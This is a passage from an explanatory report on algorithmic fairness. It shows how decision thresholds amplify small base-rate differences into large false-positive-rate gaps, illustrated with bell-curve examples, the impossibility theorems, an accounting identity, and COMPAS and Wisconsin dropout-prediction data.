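| 4 | 80.0% | 63.4% | 1.26 | 1.83 | 16.6 points |

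Scanlan generated all four rows from the same pair of bell curves, with averages half a standard deviation apart, and changed only the hiring cutoff. Yet employer 1 looks worst by the ratio of hiring rates, employer 4 by the ratio of rejection rates and employer 3 by the gap between the rates. Scanlan argues that a sound measure should give all four employers the same result, and he proposes using the two groups' hiring rates to calculate the distance between the underlying averages, in standard deviations.

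This method works for the FPRs in the bell-curve example, giving a distance of 0.40 at both the 50% and the 60% thresholds. But, as Scanlan acknowledges, it assumes that the underlying distributions are bell curves, which is rarely certain. It also covers less than an audit of false positives usually does, because it shows that the groups themselves have not changed but doesn't capture how the consequences differ between a threshold that wrongly flags 69 more people in A than in B and one that wrongly flags 8 more. Nor does the distance measure the base-rate gap, since the same two-point gap would be only 0.2 standard deviations if the risks were spread twice as widely.

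### A census experiment with rising thresholds

The difference between the two measures is especially large in an experiment in Pollanen's *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). The paper studies systems that flag anyone who matches enough items on a list of suspicious attributes. Pollanen used US census records for 30,162 people and chose 15 attributes, such as long working hours, large capital gains, a graduate degree and being married. The data contain no criminals or other targets, so he treated everyone as innocent and every flag as a false alert.

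Of the six groups he compared, Asian and Pacific Islander men matched the most attributes, 3.68 on average, and black women matched the fewest, 1.49. The false-alert rates for these two groups were:

| Matches needed for a flag | Asian and Pacific Islander men | Black women | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 | 52.7 points |
| 4 | 51.3% | 5.9% | 8.7 | 45.4 points |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 | 32.1 points |
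| 6 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 30.3 | 18.9 points |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 107 | 7.6 points |

The ratio roughly doubles with each additional match, but the gap shrinks from 53 points to 8. Pollanen emphasizes the ratio and concludes that adjusting the threshold cannot remove the disparity. That is true in relative terms, and higher thresholds concentrate the remaining alerts on fewer groups. Asian and Pacific Islander men were 2% of the population. They received 5% of the false alerts when a flag needed five matches and 17% when it needed eight. But a far smaller share of these men received a false alert at the higher thresholds.

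The ratio of 107 is also unstable, because the rates imply that only one of the 1,399 black women in the sample reached seven matches. If a second had, the ratio would have been about 54. The earlier rows are based on more people and show the same trend.

The groups in the experiment differ in exposure, meaning how often their members match the list by chance. Neither group contains any positives, so the base-rate gap is zero, the multiplier is undefined, and the experiment does not show what a difference in base rates does. In Pollanen's invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and a system checks 100 attributes. If each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching a resident of one neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the other, a rule that requires three matches produces about 1,400 false alerts in the first and 32,300 in the second.

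*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) later applies the idea to courts. It models two groups, in each of which 3% of people would be rearrested for a violent offence. The tool counts ten risk markers that police contact tends to produce, such as earlier arrests. Each marker appears in 15% of negatives in the less-policed group and 35% in the more-policed group, while positives have the same chance of each marker in both. The FPR is 1.1% in the less-policed group and 14.8% in the more-policed group, even though the base rates are equal. The count is also not calibrated, because the same high count implies a much lower risk in the more-policed group. A flag is right 64% of the time in the less-policed group and 11% of the time in the more-policed group.

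The FPR gap in this model therefore has a different cause from the gaps in the tables above, where everyone with the same score has the same risk. An auditor could not tell the two causes apart from the two FPRs alone, but could do so by checking how often people with the same score have the outcome in each group.

### When one group's risks are more spread out

When the spreads differ, the higher FPR can belong to the group with the lower base rate, as the previous section showed, and the gap can be large. Suppose half of group A has a risk of 90% and half a risk of 12%, while 80% of group B has a risk of 55% and 20% a risk of 25%. With 1,000 people in each group and a threshold of 50%, the expected numbers are:

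| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 49% |
| People flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Negatives | 490 | 510 |
| False positives | 50 | 360 |
| FPR | 10% | 71% |
| False-negative rate | 12% | 10% |

This gap of about 60 points arises because most people in B have risks just above the threshold, where nearly half of those flagged are negatives. The people flagged in A have risks of 90%, so only a tenth of them are negatives. The difference in base rates contributes almost nothing to the gap. If everyone in B had a risk two points higher, the base rates would be equal and B's FPR would still be 70%.

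As with Hedden's two rooms of coins, the scores are exactly right and the difference comes from the spread of risks. In the example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, by contrast, the score separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, and the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR at every shared threshold.

The threshold can again determine which group has the higher FPR. Suppose A's risks follow a bell curve around 51% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and B's follow one around 49% with a standard deviation of 15 points. At a threshold of 40%, the FPRs are 98% in A and 63% in B, because A's risks are more concentrated and almost all of them are above the threshold. At 60%, the FPRs are 3% in A and 14% in B, because almost all of A's risks are now below the threshold.

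### How weak predictors concentrate a group's risks

One common reason for unequal spread is that the model has more informative data about one group than about the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that the spread of a group's risks around its base rate depends on how well the model's information predicts the outcome. Most people have risks near 0% or 100% when the information predicts the outcome very well, and near the average when it predicts poorly.

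In group A above, for instance, the model must use some piece of information to distinguish the people with a 90% risk from those with a 12% risk. Without that information, it would give everyone in the group the average risk, 51%. The scores would still be calibrated, but the model would flag everyone, and the group's FPR would rise from 10% to 100%.

The link between information and spread can be made exact. The average risk of a group's positives exceeds that of its negatives by

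v / [m(1 − m)]

where v is again the variance of the group's risks and m is the base rate. In group A, the positives' average risk is 61 points higher than the negatives'. In group B, the difference is only 6 points. When the base rate is fixed, risks can be widely spread only if they separate positives from negatives well.

Another common measure of separation is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Perfect scores have an AUC of 1, and random scores have an expected AUC of 0.5. In the example, the AUC is 0.89 for group A and 0.60 for group B.

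*Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) discusses the most extreme version of this problem, in which calibrated scores are certain about every member of one group, giving each a 0 or a 1, and much less confident about the members of another. It warns that a single threshold could then do a disservice to the less well understood group. Its argument concerns differences in the scores, which could exist even if better information would show that the groups' risks were similar.

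A decision maker could also create the problem deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants, who in this example tend to live in zip codes with high default rates. The bank could score applicants using only their zip codes, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the scores will be calibrated. But the bank will reject nearly all creditworthy black applicants, because their scores will reflect the high average risk of their neighbourhoods.

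### Lowering the false-positive rate with worse predictions

Weak predictors pull a group's scores towards its average, so they raise the group's FPR if the average is above the threshold and can lower it if the average is below. Corbett-Davies and Goel demonstrated this with data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where about 21% of the black defendants and 12% of the white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. They built a model to estimate each defendant's risk and set the threshold at 25%. The AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the model ranked people about equally well in both groups, but black defendants had a much higher FPR.

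The authors then deliberately made the scores for black defendants less informative. They combined low-risk and high-risk defendants and gave everyone in the combined group its average risk, as if the model had lost the information that distinguished them. They repeated this with increasingly large groups. The scores moved towards the black defendants' average, which was below the threshold, so the model flagged fewer of them and their FPR fell. It reached the white defendants' rate when the AUC for black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

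Giving people with different risks the same score can lower or raise the false-positive rate (FPR), depending on the threshold. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 32% risk and another 100 each have a 10% risk. A 25% threshold flags the first 100, of whom 68 are negatives. There are 158 negatives in total, so the FPR is 43%. If the model combines the two sets, everyone scores 21%, so the rule flags nobody and the FPR falls to zero, but the rule also misses the 32 positives it had flagged before. With a 15% threshold, combining the sets would cause the rule to flag all 200 people, and the FPR would rise from 43% to 100%.

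Corbett-Davies and Goel use the experiment to answer researchers who had suggested that requiring equal FPRs would encourage designers to collect better information about the group with the higher FPR. In Broward County, the model was already slightly better at ranking black defendants, and a designer could have met the requirement by discarding information about them. A perfect predictor would give both groups an FPR of zero, but a predictor that uses only a group's base rate also gives that group an FPR of zero when its average risk is below the threshold. The FPR alone is therefore a poor measure of how good the predictions are.

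Even with equal FPRs, the black defendants above the threshold for detention were no longer the riskiest ones. The model had averaged the scores of low-risk and high-risk defendants, which put some low-risk defendants above the threshold.

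## Why the scores differ little and the decisions differ much

When scores are accurate, a group's average score equals its base rate. Groups with base rates of 51% and 49% therefore have average scores two points apart, whether the gap in their false-positive rates is 100 points or one. A large gap in false-positive rates arises mostly when the institution turns the scores into decisions.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) study this step in *Mind the Gap*, using a hiring example with the same numbers. A company's managers have hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. The company then trains a model to predict the managers' choice from the applicant's sex alone, and hires everyone with a score of at least 50%. Every man scores 51% and every woman 49%, so the company now hires all the men and none of the women.

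Plecko and Bareinboim count each decision as 1 (hired) or 0 (rejected), subtract the person's score, and call the result the margin complement. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman, a difference of 98 points. The 100-point gap in hiring therefore consists of two points from the scores and 98 from the threshold. A threshold of 60% would also remove the hiring gap, because the company would hire nobody.

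The paper extends this split to the causal routes by which sex might affect hiring, such as education. Under its causal assumptions, each route contributes as much to the gap in the best possible scores as to the gap in the outcome. Any further difference in the decisions comes from the threshold.

### The average score among negatives

The same split works for false positives. If we give each negative a 1 when the rule flags them and a 0 when it does not, the average is the group's FPR. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) averages the negatives' scores instead and calls the result the generalized false-positive rate. For accurate scores, this is the negatives' average risk, which is m − v/(1 − m) for a base rate m and a variance v (see the previous section).

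If the variance is the same in both groups, the gap between the two averages is

(m_A − m_B) × [1 − v / ((1 − m_A)(1 − m_B))]

With base rates of 51% and 49%, the term in square brackets is always between 0 and 1, so the gap between the negatives' average scores cannot exceed two points. For the bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 points, v is 0.0025, and the negatives' average scores are 50.5% in A and 48.5% in B, a gap of 2.0 points. At a 50% threshold, the two groups' FPRs differ by 15.7 points, so applying the threshold adds 13.7 points to the gap.

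The two gaps are closely related, because the average score among negatives equals the FPR averaged over every threshold from 0% to 100%. A person with a score of 60% reaches every threshold up to 60%, which is 60% of all thresholds. Averaging that share over the negatives therefore gives their average score.

In the 51/49 case, the FPR gap is 100 points for thresholds between 49% and 51% and zero for all others, so it averages two points over all thresholds. For the bell curves, the gap is large only for thresholds near 50% and again averages about two points. But an institution uses only one threshold, and if that threshold is near the groups' average risk, the gap is much larger than the average.

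The gap in average scores is sure to be this small only when the two groups' risks have similar spreads. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, where most of group B had risks just above the threshold, the base rates were still 51% and 49%, but the average score among negatives was 20% in group A and 46% in group B, a large gap that existed even before anyone applied a threshold.

### The impossibility theorem

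The best-known theorem about fairness in risk scores concerns these averages. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a population in which each combination of recorded features has a known share of positives. A score assignment sorts people into bins according to their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives everyone in a bin the same score. The authors define three conditions:

- Calibration: the scores are calibrated within each group.
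- Balance for the negative class: the average score among negatives is the same in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: the average score among positives is the same in both groups.

The theorem is that an assignment can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible, meaning that cases with the same features are either all positive or all negative.

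The main step of the proof is short. Let x be the average score among a group's negatives and y the average among its positives. Calibration makes the group's total score equal its number of positives, so

(1 − m)x + my = m

which rearranges to

1 − y = x(1 − m)/m

If x and y are the same in both groups but m differs, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Every negative then has a score of 0 and every positive a score of 1, which is perfect prediction.

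Pleiss and colleagues graph this equation with x on one axis and 1 − y on the other. Each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line that starts at (0, 0), where prediction is perfect, and ends where everyone's score is the base rate. The two lines meet only at (0, 0), so without perfect prediction the groups can't have the same x and the same y. But with base rates of 51% and 49%, the lines are close together, ending at (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), only 0.02 apart on each axis.

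The exact theorem does not show how large a violation must be, but Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a small relative error, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In the 51/49 case, calibration is exact and the two groups' average scores have a relative difference of about 4% among both negatives and positives, so the scores nearly meet all three conditions. With an error of that size, base rates can differ by up to about 27 points under the bound in the proof, even without near-perfect prediction, and the gap here is only 2 points. The FPRs are still 100% and 0%, because the balance conditions compare average scores, which the threshold does not affect.

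### An identity for the total imbalance

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much imbalance there must be when the conditions fail. They assume only that the scores are calibrated for the two groups combined, so the scores may be miscalibrated within each group. For an outcome that either happens or does not, they prove that

w₀D₀ + w₁D₁ + C = MSE × [P(A | positive) − P(A | negative)]

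D₀ is A's average score among negatives minus B's, and D₁ is the same difference among positives. C is a weighted sum of the miscalibration at each score, which is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at that score. MSE is the mean-squared error, the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0). The expression in square brackets is A's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

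The weight w₀ is the share of people who are negatives, multiplied by A's share of those negatives and by B's share of them. w₁ is the same product for positives. Imbalance therefore gets the most weight when an outcome is common and both groups are well represented among the people who have it.

In the 51/49 case with 1,000 people in each group, group A makes up 51% of the positives and 49% of the negatives, a difference of 0.02. The MSE is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25, so the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. On the left-hand side, C is zero because the scores are calibrated within each group. D₀ and D₁ are both 0.02, and each weight is about 0.125, so the imbalance terms also add up to 0.005. This total is smaller than the two-point gaps because the weights add up to only a quarter.

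The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows from the identity because, if all the terms on the left are zero, either the MSE is zero or the groups have equal base rates. The identity also links accuracy to fairness, since a lower MSE reduces the total. Elzayn and Goldin checked this on the COMPAS data by training models with different numbers of features. The more accurate models had lower totals, and the measured values closely followed the formula.

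The total can be small even when the imbalances are large, because positive and negative terms can cancel. In the example with unequal spreads, A's average score is 26 points lower than B's among negatives and 29 points higher among positives, but these imbalances almost offset each other, so the total is only 0.0033. Elzayn and Goldin point out that an arithmetic offset is not necessarily ethically acceptable.

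This identity does not include the threshold. For the bell curves, the total is about 0.005 whatever the threshold, but the FPR gap is 15.7 points at a threshold of 50% and 1.7 points at 60%. A small total for the scores therefore does not usefully limit the FPR gap.

### The same identity applied to decisions

Elzayn and Goldin extend the identity to decisions by giving each decision a score. Everyone flagged gets the overall PPV for the two groups combined. Everyone else gets the overall false omission rate (FOR), the share of all unflagged people who are positives. The imbalance terms then become

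(PPV − FOR) × (w₀ × FPR gap + w₁ × TPR gap)

where TPR is the true-positive rate. The rest of the total comes from differences between the groups in PPV and FOR. The FPR gap does appear this time, but the formula multiplies it by PPV − FOR, the amount by which a flag raises a person's chance of being a positive.

In the 51/49 case, 51% of the flagged people are positives and so are 49% of the others. PPV − FOR is therefore 0.02, and a 100-point FPR gap shrinks to two points:

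| | Everyone at 51% or 49% | Bell curves, standard deviation 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| FPR gap at a 50% threshold | 100 points | 15.7 points |
| Overall PPV | 51.0% | 54.1% |
| Overall FOR | 49.0% | 45.9% |
| FPR gap × (PPV − FOR) | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Total in the identity | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Elzayn and Goldin note that the error-rate gaps account for little of the total when the flags are uninformative. A flag is barely informative when almost everyone is close to the threshold, which is also when the FPR gap is largest. The small factor is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much the groups' estimated risks differ. But if an institution detains everyone it flags, each person is either detained or not, even when the groups' estimated risks differ by only two percentage points. Each flagged negative bears the full burden, and the FPR gap measures how much more often negatives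 are flagged in one group than in the other.

### Why the base-rate term looks so small

Chouldechova derives another identity, which applies directly to error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. The decision rule correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of the group's actual positives. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, and dividing the number of false positives by the number of actual negatives gives the FPR. The identity holds for any decision rule that flags some actual positives, even if its scores are badly calibrated.

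The formula implies that two groups with different base rates but the same PPV cannot have both equal FPRs and equal FNRs, provided the rule flags some positives and makes some false positives. This is Chouldechova's version of the impossibility result. It concerns decisions at a particular threshold, whereas the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns average scores.

The formula can make the effect of a small base-rate gap look negligible. The odds p/(1 − p) are 1.04 in A and 0.96 in B, so if the groups had equal PPVs and equal FNRs, A's FPR would be only 8% higher than B's. With B's FPR at 38.2%, A's would be 41.4%, about three points higher.

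A common threshold doesn't hold the FNRs equal, however. For the bell curves, the ratio of A's FPR to B's is the product of three ratios:

| Threshold | Ratio of FPRs | From base-rate odds | From PPVs | From true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.34 |
| 60% | 2.67 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 2.49 |

At a 50% threshold, the rule flags 61.8% of A's positives and 46.1% of B's, so the ratio of true-positive rates is 1.34. This ratio contributes far more to the FPR ratio than the base-rate odds do. The PPV term slightly lowers the FPR ratio because flags are correct 54.4% of the time in A and 53.6% in B.

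The true-positive rate and the FPR both rise because the two-point difference in risk brings extra people over the threshold, about half of them positives and half negatives. The higher true-positive rate does not cause the higher FPR. In the formula, the base-rate odds capture only the change in the numbers of positives and negatives, and the extra flags enter through the FNR. A calculation that holds the FNR fixed therefore leaves out most of the effect of the small difference in risk.

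### Why nearly equal rates can still be possible

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that the impossibility results matter less in practice than researchers often assume, because practitioners rarely need exactly equal rates and a difference of a few percentage points may be acceptable. It therefore looks for combinations of false-positive rate, false-negative rate and a third measure in which each is nearly equal across groups.

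When the third measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, they find a simple formula. Suppose each measure may differ between groups by at most γ, and the base rates differ by d. If d is at least 2γ, the share of all possible pairs of FPR and FNR that are compatible with these limits is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With base rates of 30% and 50% and a tolerance of five points, this comes to 75%. With a two-point base-rate gap, a tolerance of one point is enough to make every pair compatible. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of 1 − FNR and 1 − FPR, and the base rate sets the weights. If both groups have the same FPR and FNR, a two-point difference in the weights changes accuracy by at most two points, which a one-point tolerance on each measure can cover.

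There is no such simple formula when PPV replaces accuracy, so Bell and colleagues counted the possible combinations by computer, rounding every rate to a whole percentage point. Raising the tolerance from zero to ten points increased the number of combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. The number was highest when both base rates were near 50%.

They then tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, using data on Ukrainian exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and a US census survey. For each combination, an optimization program searched for a list of people to flag that had nearly equal FPRs, FNRs and PPVs across groups without lowering overall PPV. It found one for 29 of the 32. One failure was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. The program succeeded for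 travel time in the US survey, where base rates differed more across racial groups (about 21 points) but were closer to 50%.

These results are compatible with a large FPR gap at a common threshold. The program chose people using their recorded outcomes, which an institution does not know when it decides. A successful search therefore proves only that a suitable list exists, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to find it. The list also need not consist of everyone above a single score.

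The bell curves show how both findings can be true of the same people:

| | A at a 50% threshold | B at a 50% threshold | A at a 52% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 53.9% | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| FNR | 38.2% | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| PPV | 54.4% | 53.6% | 55.6% |

With a 50% threshold for both groups, the PPVs are less than a point apart, but the FPRs and FNRs each differ by 15.7 points. Raising only A's threshold to 52% nearly equalizes the FPRs and FNRs and widens the PPV gap to only 2.0 points. All three measures are then nearly equal between the groups, as Bell and colleagues would expect with such similar base rates, but the institution is applying different risk thresholds to the two groups.

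A common threshold can sometimes achieve near-equality too, if it is far enough from the average. Bell and colleagues find that flagging fewer people tends to make it easier to satisfy all three limits. With a 60% threshold for both groups, the FPRs, FNRs and PPVs all differ by less than three percentage points, but the rule flags only about 2.5% of people and misses more than 95% of the positives in each group.

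## What recorded data show, and how far the recorded gap can be trusted

The groups in the tables above are invented, so we know their risks exactly. Records from real systems show what base-rate and FPR gaps look like in practice. But records contain errors, and a threshold can amplify an error in a recorded base rate as much as it amplifies a real difference.

### COMPAS in Broward County

The best-known figures come from a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. A defendant counted as a positive if arrested for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court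 hearings.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The tool labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a flag. For the defendants with enough follow-up, the counts were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Positives | 1,901 | 966 |
| Negatives | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| False positives | 805 | 349 |
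| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

In the COMPAS data, the base rates of recorded rearrest differ by 12.1 percentage points and the false-positive rates by 21.4, or 1.8 times as much. COMPAS is therefore a poor example of a tiny difference producing a huge disparity, because the base-rate gap is six times as large as in the 51/49 case and the amplification is moderate.

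Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected ProPublica's conclusion that the tool was biased. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, it argued that the fair way to compare the groups was by how often the tool's predictions were right, not by error rates. The groups look similar on that measure, with PPVs of 63% and 59%. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) calculates as 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

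Meeting Northpointe's standard exactly would have made the FPR gap larger. Downey (2018), in *Recidivism*, recalculated the error rates on the assumption that flagged defendants had the same chance of rearrest in both groups, as did unflagged defendants. Across all defendants, 61% of those flagged and 31% of those not flagged were rearrested. For these rates to be consistent with base rates of 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, the tool would have to flag 67% of black defendants and 27% of white defendants. The FPRs would then be 53% and 17%, a gap of 36 points instead of 21. Downey calls the real tool "tempered", because its error rates respond less to the base rate than this calculation implies.

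ProPublica also ran a regression that held constant each person's age, sex, earlier crimes and later rearrest. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to score 5 or more. But the regression again compares people with the same outcome, so it can show a difference even if the scores are accurate. In the 51/49 case, the same regression would show that group membership completely determines the flag.

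Calibration is a more direct test. In ProPublica's data, black defendants had higher rearrest rates than white defendants in every risk category, so the scores did not overstate black defendants' recorded risk relative to that of white defendants.

The scores fail this test when the groups are men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel find that women with a score of 7 are rearrested less than half the time, while men with the same score are rearrested more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 is about as risky as a man with a 5. So Downey finds a higher FPR for women than their base rate would suggest, an excess that comes from the scores and that better scores could remove.

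### Other thresholds and violent rearrest

ProPublica repeated its analysis with a higher threshold, and it also examined a separate COMPAS score for violent crime. The results differ a great deal. Each cell gives the figure for black defendants first:

| Outcome and flagged scores | Base rates | FPRs | Base-rate gap | FPR gap | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest, 5 to 10 | 51.4%, 39.4% | 44.8%, 23.5% | 12.1 points | 21.4 points | 1.8 |
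| Any rearrest, 8 to 10 | 51.4%, 39.4% | 16%, 5% | 12.1 points | 11 points | 0.9 |
| Violent rearrest, 5 to 10 | 13.9%, 9.1% | 38.1%, 18.5% | 4.8 points | 19.7 points | 4.1 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded rates where the counts are available.)

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 halves the FPR gap, but the ratio of the FPRs rises from 1.9 to about 3, as in the bell-curve examples.

The multiplier is largest for violent rearrest because the risks fall within a narrower range. Among black defendants, the rate of any rearrest was 63% for those flagged and 35% for those not flagged, a difference of 28 points. For violent rearrest, the rates were 21% and 9%, a difference of only 12 points. A base-rate gap of 4.8 points is large compared with 12 points, so it moves many people across the threshold.

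Rare outcomes may therefore be the most realistic route to a large multiplier. Suppose 3% of one group and 2% of another will have the outcome, the threshold is 5%, and accurate scores have an AUC of 0.75 in both groups. If the underlying signal follows bell curves, as in the earlier example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the FPRs are about 15% and 7%, which gives a multiplier of 8. The base-rate gap is only one point, but the first group's risk is 50% higher than the second's. According to Pollanen, between 2% and 5% of defendants in most US jurisdictions are rearrested for a violent felony before trial, so many courts could see base-rate gaps of at most one or two points.

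The violent-rearrest figures depend heavily on which defendants an analyst includes. In ProPublica's table, 11.4% of all 6,454 defendants had a violent rearrest, compared with 17.3% in a smaller file of 4,743 people that Pollanen uses. Corbett-Davies and Goel's base rates, 21% for black defendants and 12% for white defendants, are in line with the smaller file. The gap between these rates is 9 points, nearly twice ProPublica's.

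### Does policing explain the violent-rearrest gap?

In the smaller file, Pollanen finds that the false-positive rate for COMPAS's high-risk label for violence was 14.2% for black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants, a ratio of 2.9. Black defendants had an average of 3.54 recorded risk factors and white defendants 1.96, a ratio of 1.8. Pollanen thinks this fits his model of heavier policing, in which the false-positive rate grows faster than the number of risk factors.

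The figures are consistent with that account, but also with others. As the bell-curve examples showed, a high threshold can produce a large ratio between two groups' FPRs, regardless of why their averages differ. More recorded risk factors could reflect more policing, more offending or both. Pollanen gives no base rates by race for the defendants. He presents the comparison as an illustration and does not claim that it identifies a cause.

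A difference in base rates could produce the same ratio. One can check this by calculating the expected black FPR from the white FPR and both groups' base rates, assuming that the score separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, that the signal follows bell curves, and that both groups face the same risk threshold. For Pollanen's file, the calculation uses Corbett-Davies and Goel's base rates.

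| Outcome and flagged scores | White FPR | Black FPR expected from base rates | Black FPR recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest, 5 to 10 | 23.5% | 47% | 44.8% |
| Violent rearrest, 5 to 10 | 18.5% | 47% | 38.1% |
| Violent rearrest, high only | 4.9% | 15% | 14.2% |

In all three rows, the recorded FPR is slightly or clearly below what the base rates would produce. The recorded difference in rearrest is therefore enough to explain the disparity, with no excess to attribute to a tool that exaggerates black defendants' risk. With Corbett-Davies and Goel's base rates, the multiplier in the last row is about 1. These results don't show that the recorded base rates reflect how often people actually reoffend. The calculation would come out the same if policing inflated both the risk factors and the rearrests.

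The Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a competitor to COMPAS, has also shown such a gap. A 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, from which ProPublica took its method, found that the tool wrongly classified 42.7% of black men and 27.7% of white men as high risk. ProPublica's summary of the study gives no rearrest rates by race, so the multiplier cannot be calculated from it.

### Systems that predict which students will drop out

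Schools and colleges use similar tools, called early-warning systems, to find students who may need help. Wisconsin's public schools ran one of the largest, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether they would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of its predictions.

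The groups' base rates differed far more than in the 51/49 case. In 2019–20, just over 94% of white students and 75% of black students graduated on time, so the base rates for not graduating on time were about 6% and 25%. The gap in false-positive rates could be at most 5.3 times this 19-point gap, even if the system had flagged every black student who went on to graduate on time and none of the white students who did.

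About 70% of the students in the high-risk category graduated on time. This is the false discovery rate, which is a poor guide to the FPR. About 90% of students statewide graduate on time, so a system that flagged few students could be wrong about most of them and still have a low FPR. The predictions were still useful, since 97% of the students in the low-risk category graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues also found them more accurate for non-white students than for white students.

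Some recorded false positives may be students who graduated because their school helped them after they were flagged. Perdomo and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing students whose scores fell just above or below a category boundary. Being placed in the higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12. If the estimate held for the whole high-risk group, about 5 of every 70 apparent false positives would not have graduated on time without help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin did not systematically record what schools did in response to the scores, so nobody can identify these students.

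Pretrial records have a related problem, because a detained defendant has little opportunity to be rearrested. ProPublica excluded time in custody to address this. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider the exclusion reasonable but point out that detention itself might make a person more likely to offend later.

False-positive rates from different studies may not measure the same kind of error. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, September 2026) used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario to test ways of adjusting a model's output for fairness. The model predicts success, so a "false positive" in the paper is a struggling student who is predicted to do well and is not contacted by an adviser. In this report's terms, with dropping out as the outcome, that student is a false negative. Comparing the paper's false-positive rates with those for COMPAS would therefore mean comparing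 missed students with wrongly flagged defendants.

McConvey and colleagues find that the model flagged domestic students and those of traditional college age most often, and consistently predicted the highest success rates for international students. In a composite case based partly on their fieldwork at the college, an international student struggles with coursework in his third language, but the model predicts he will succeed because similar students completed their programmes at high rates. A flag brings help, so he misses out because his group has the lower recorded risk.

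### How close real systems come to 51/49

The largest multiplier recorded for these systems is 4.1, for violent rearrest, which is far below 50. Real scores are much more spread out than those in the 51/49 case. ProPublica found that black defendants were distributed fairly evenly across all ten COMPAS scores, while white defendants were concentrated at the lower ones.

The quality of the tool limits the multiplier. Northpointe describes an AUC of 0.70 as satisfactory. If accurate scores of that quality were applied to groups with base rates of 46% and 44%, using a threshold of 45% and the same bell-curve signal, the FPRs would differ by about 4 points. With an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, they would differ by about 18 points. Multipliers in the tens would require scores that carry almost no information about individuals, and an institution would have little reason to use such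 scores.

The recorded cases therefore support a weaker claim than the 51/49 example might suggest. Thresholds do amplify differences in practice, at least where the outcome is rare or the threshold is near the groups' averages. But in the well-documented cases, the FPR gap is a small multiple of the base-rate gap, which ranges from about 5 to 19 percentage points.

### When heavier policing changes the record

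A model learns from recorded outcomes, which may differ from the event the institution cares about. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its records show only whether police made an arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error label bias and suggest it may be the most serious obstacle to fair prediction.

The threshold amplifies label bias just as it amplifies a real difference between groups. Suppose everyone in groups A and B has a 49% chance of reoffending. Police watch group A more closely and arrest some people who have done nothing wrong, which raises its recorded reoffending rate to 51%. A model trained on the records gives everyone in A a score of 51% and everyone in B a score of 49%. With a threshold of 50%, the rule flags everyone in A and no one in B, whereas accurate scores would have led it to flag no one in either group.

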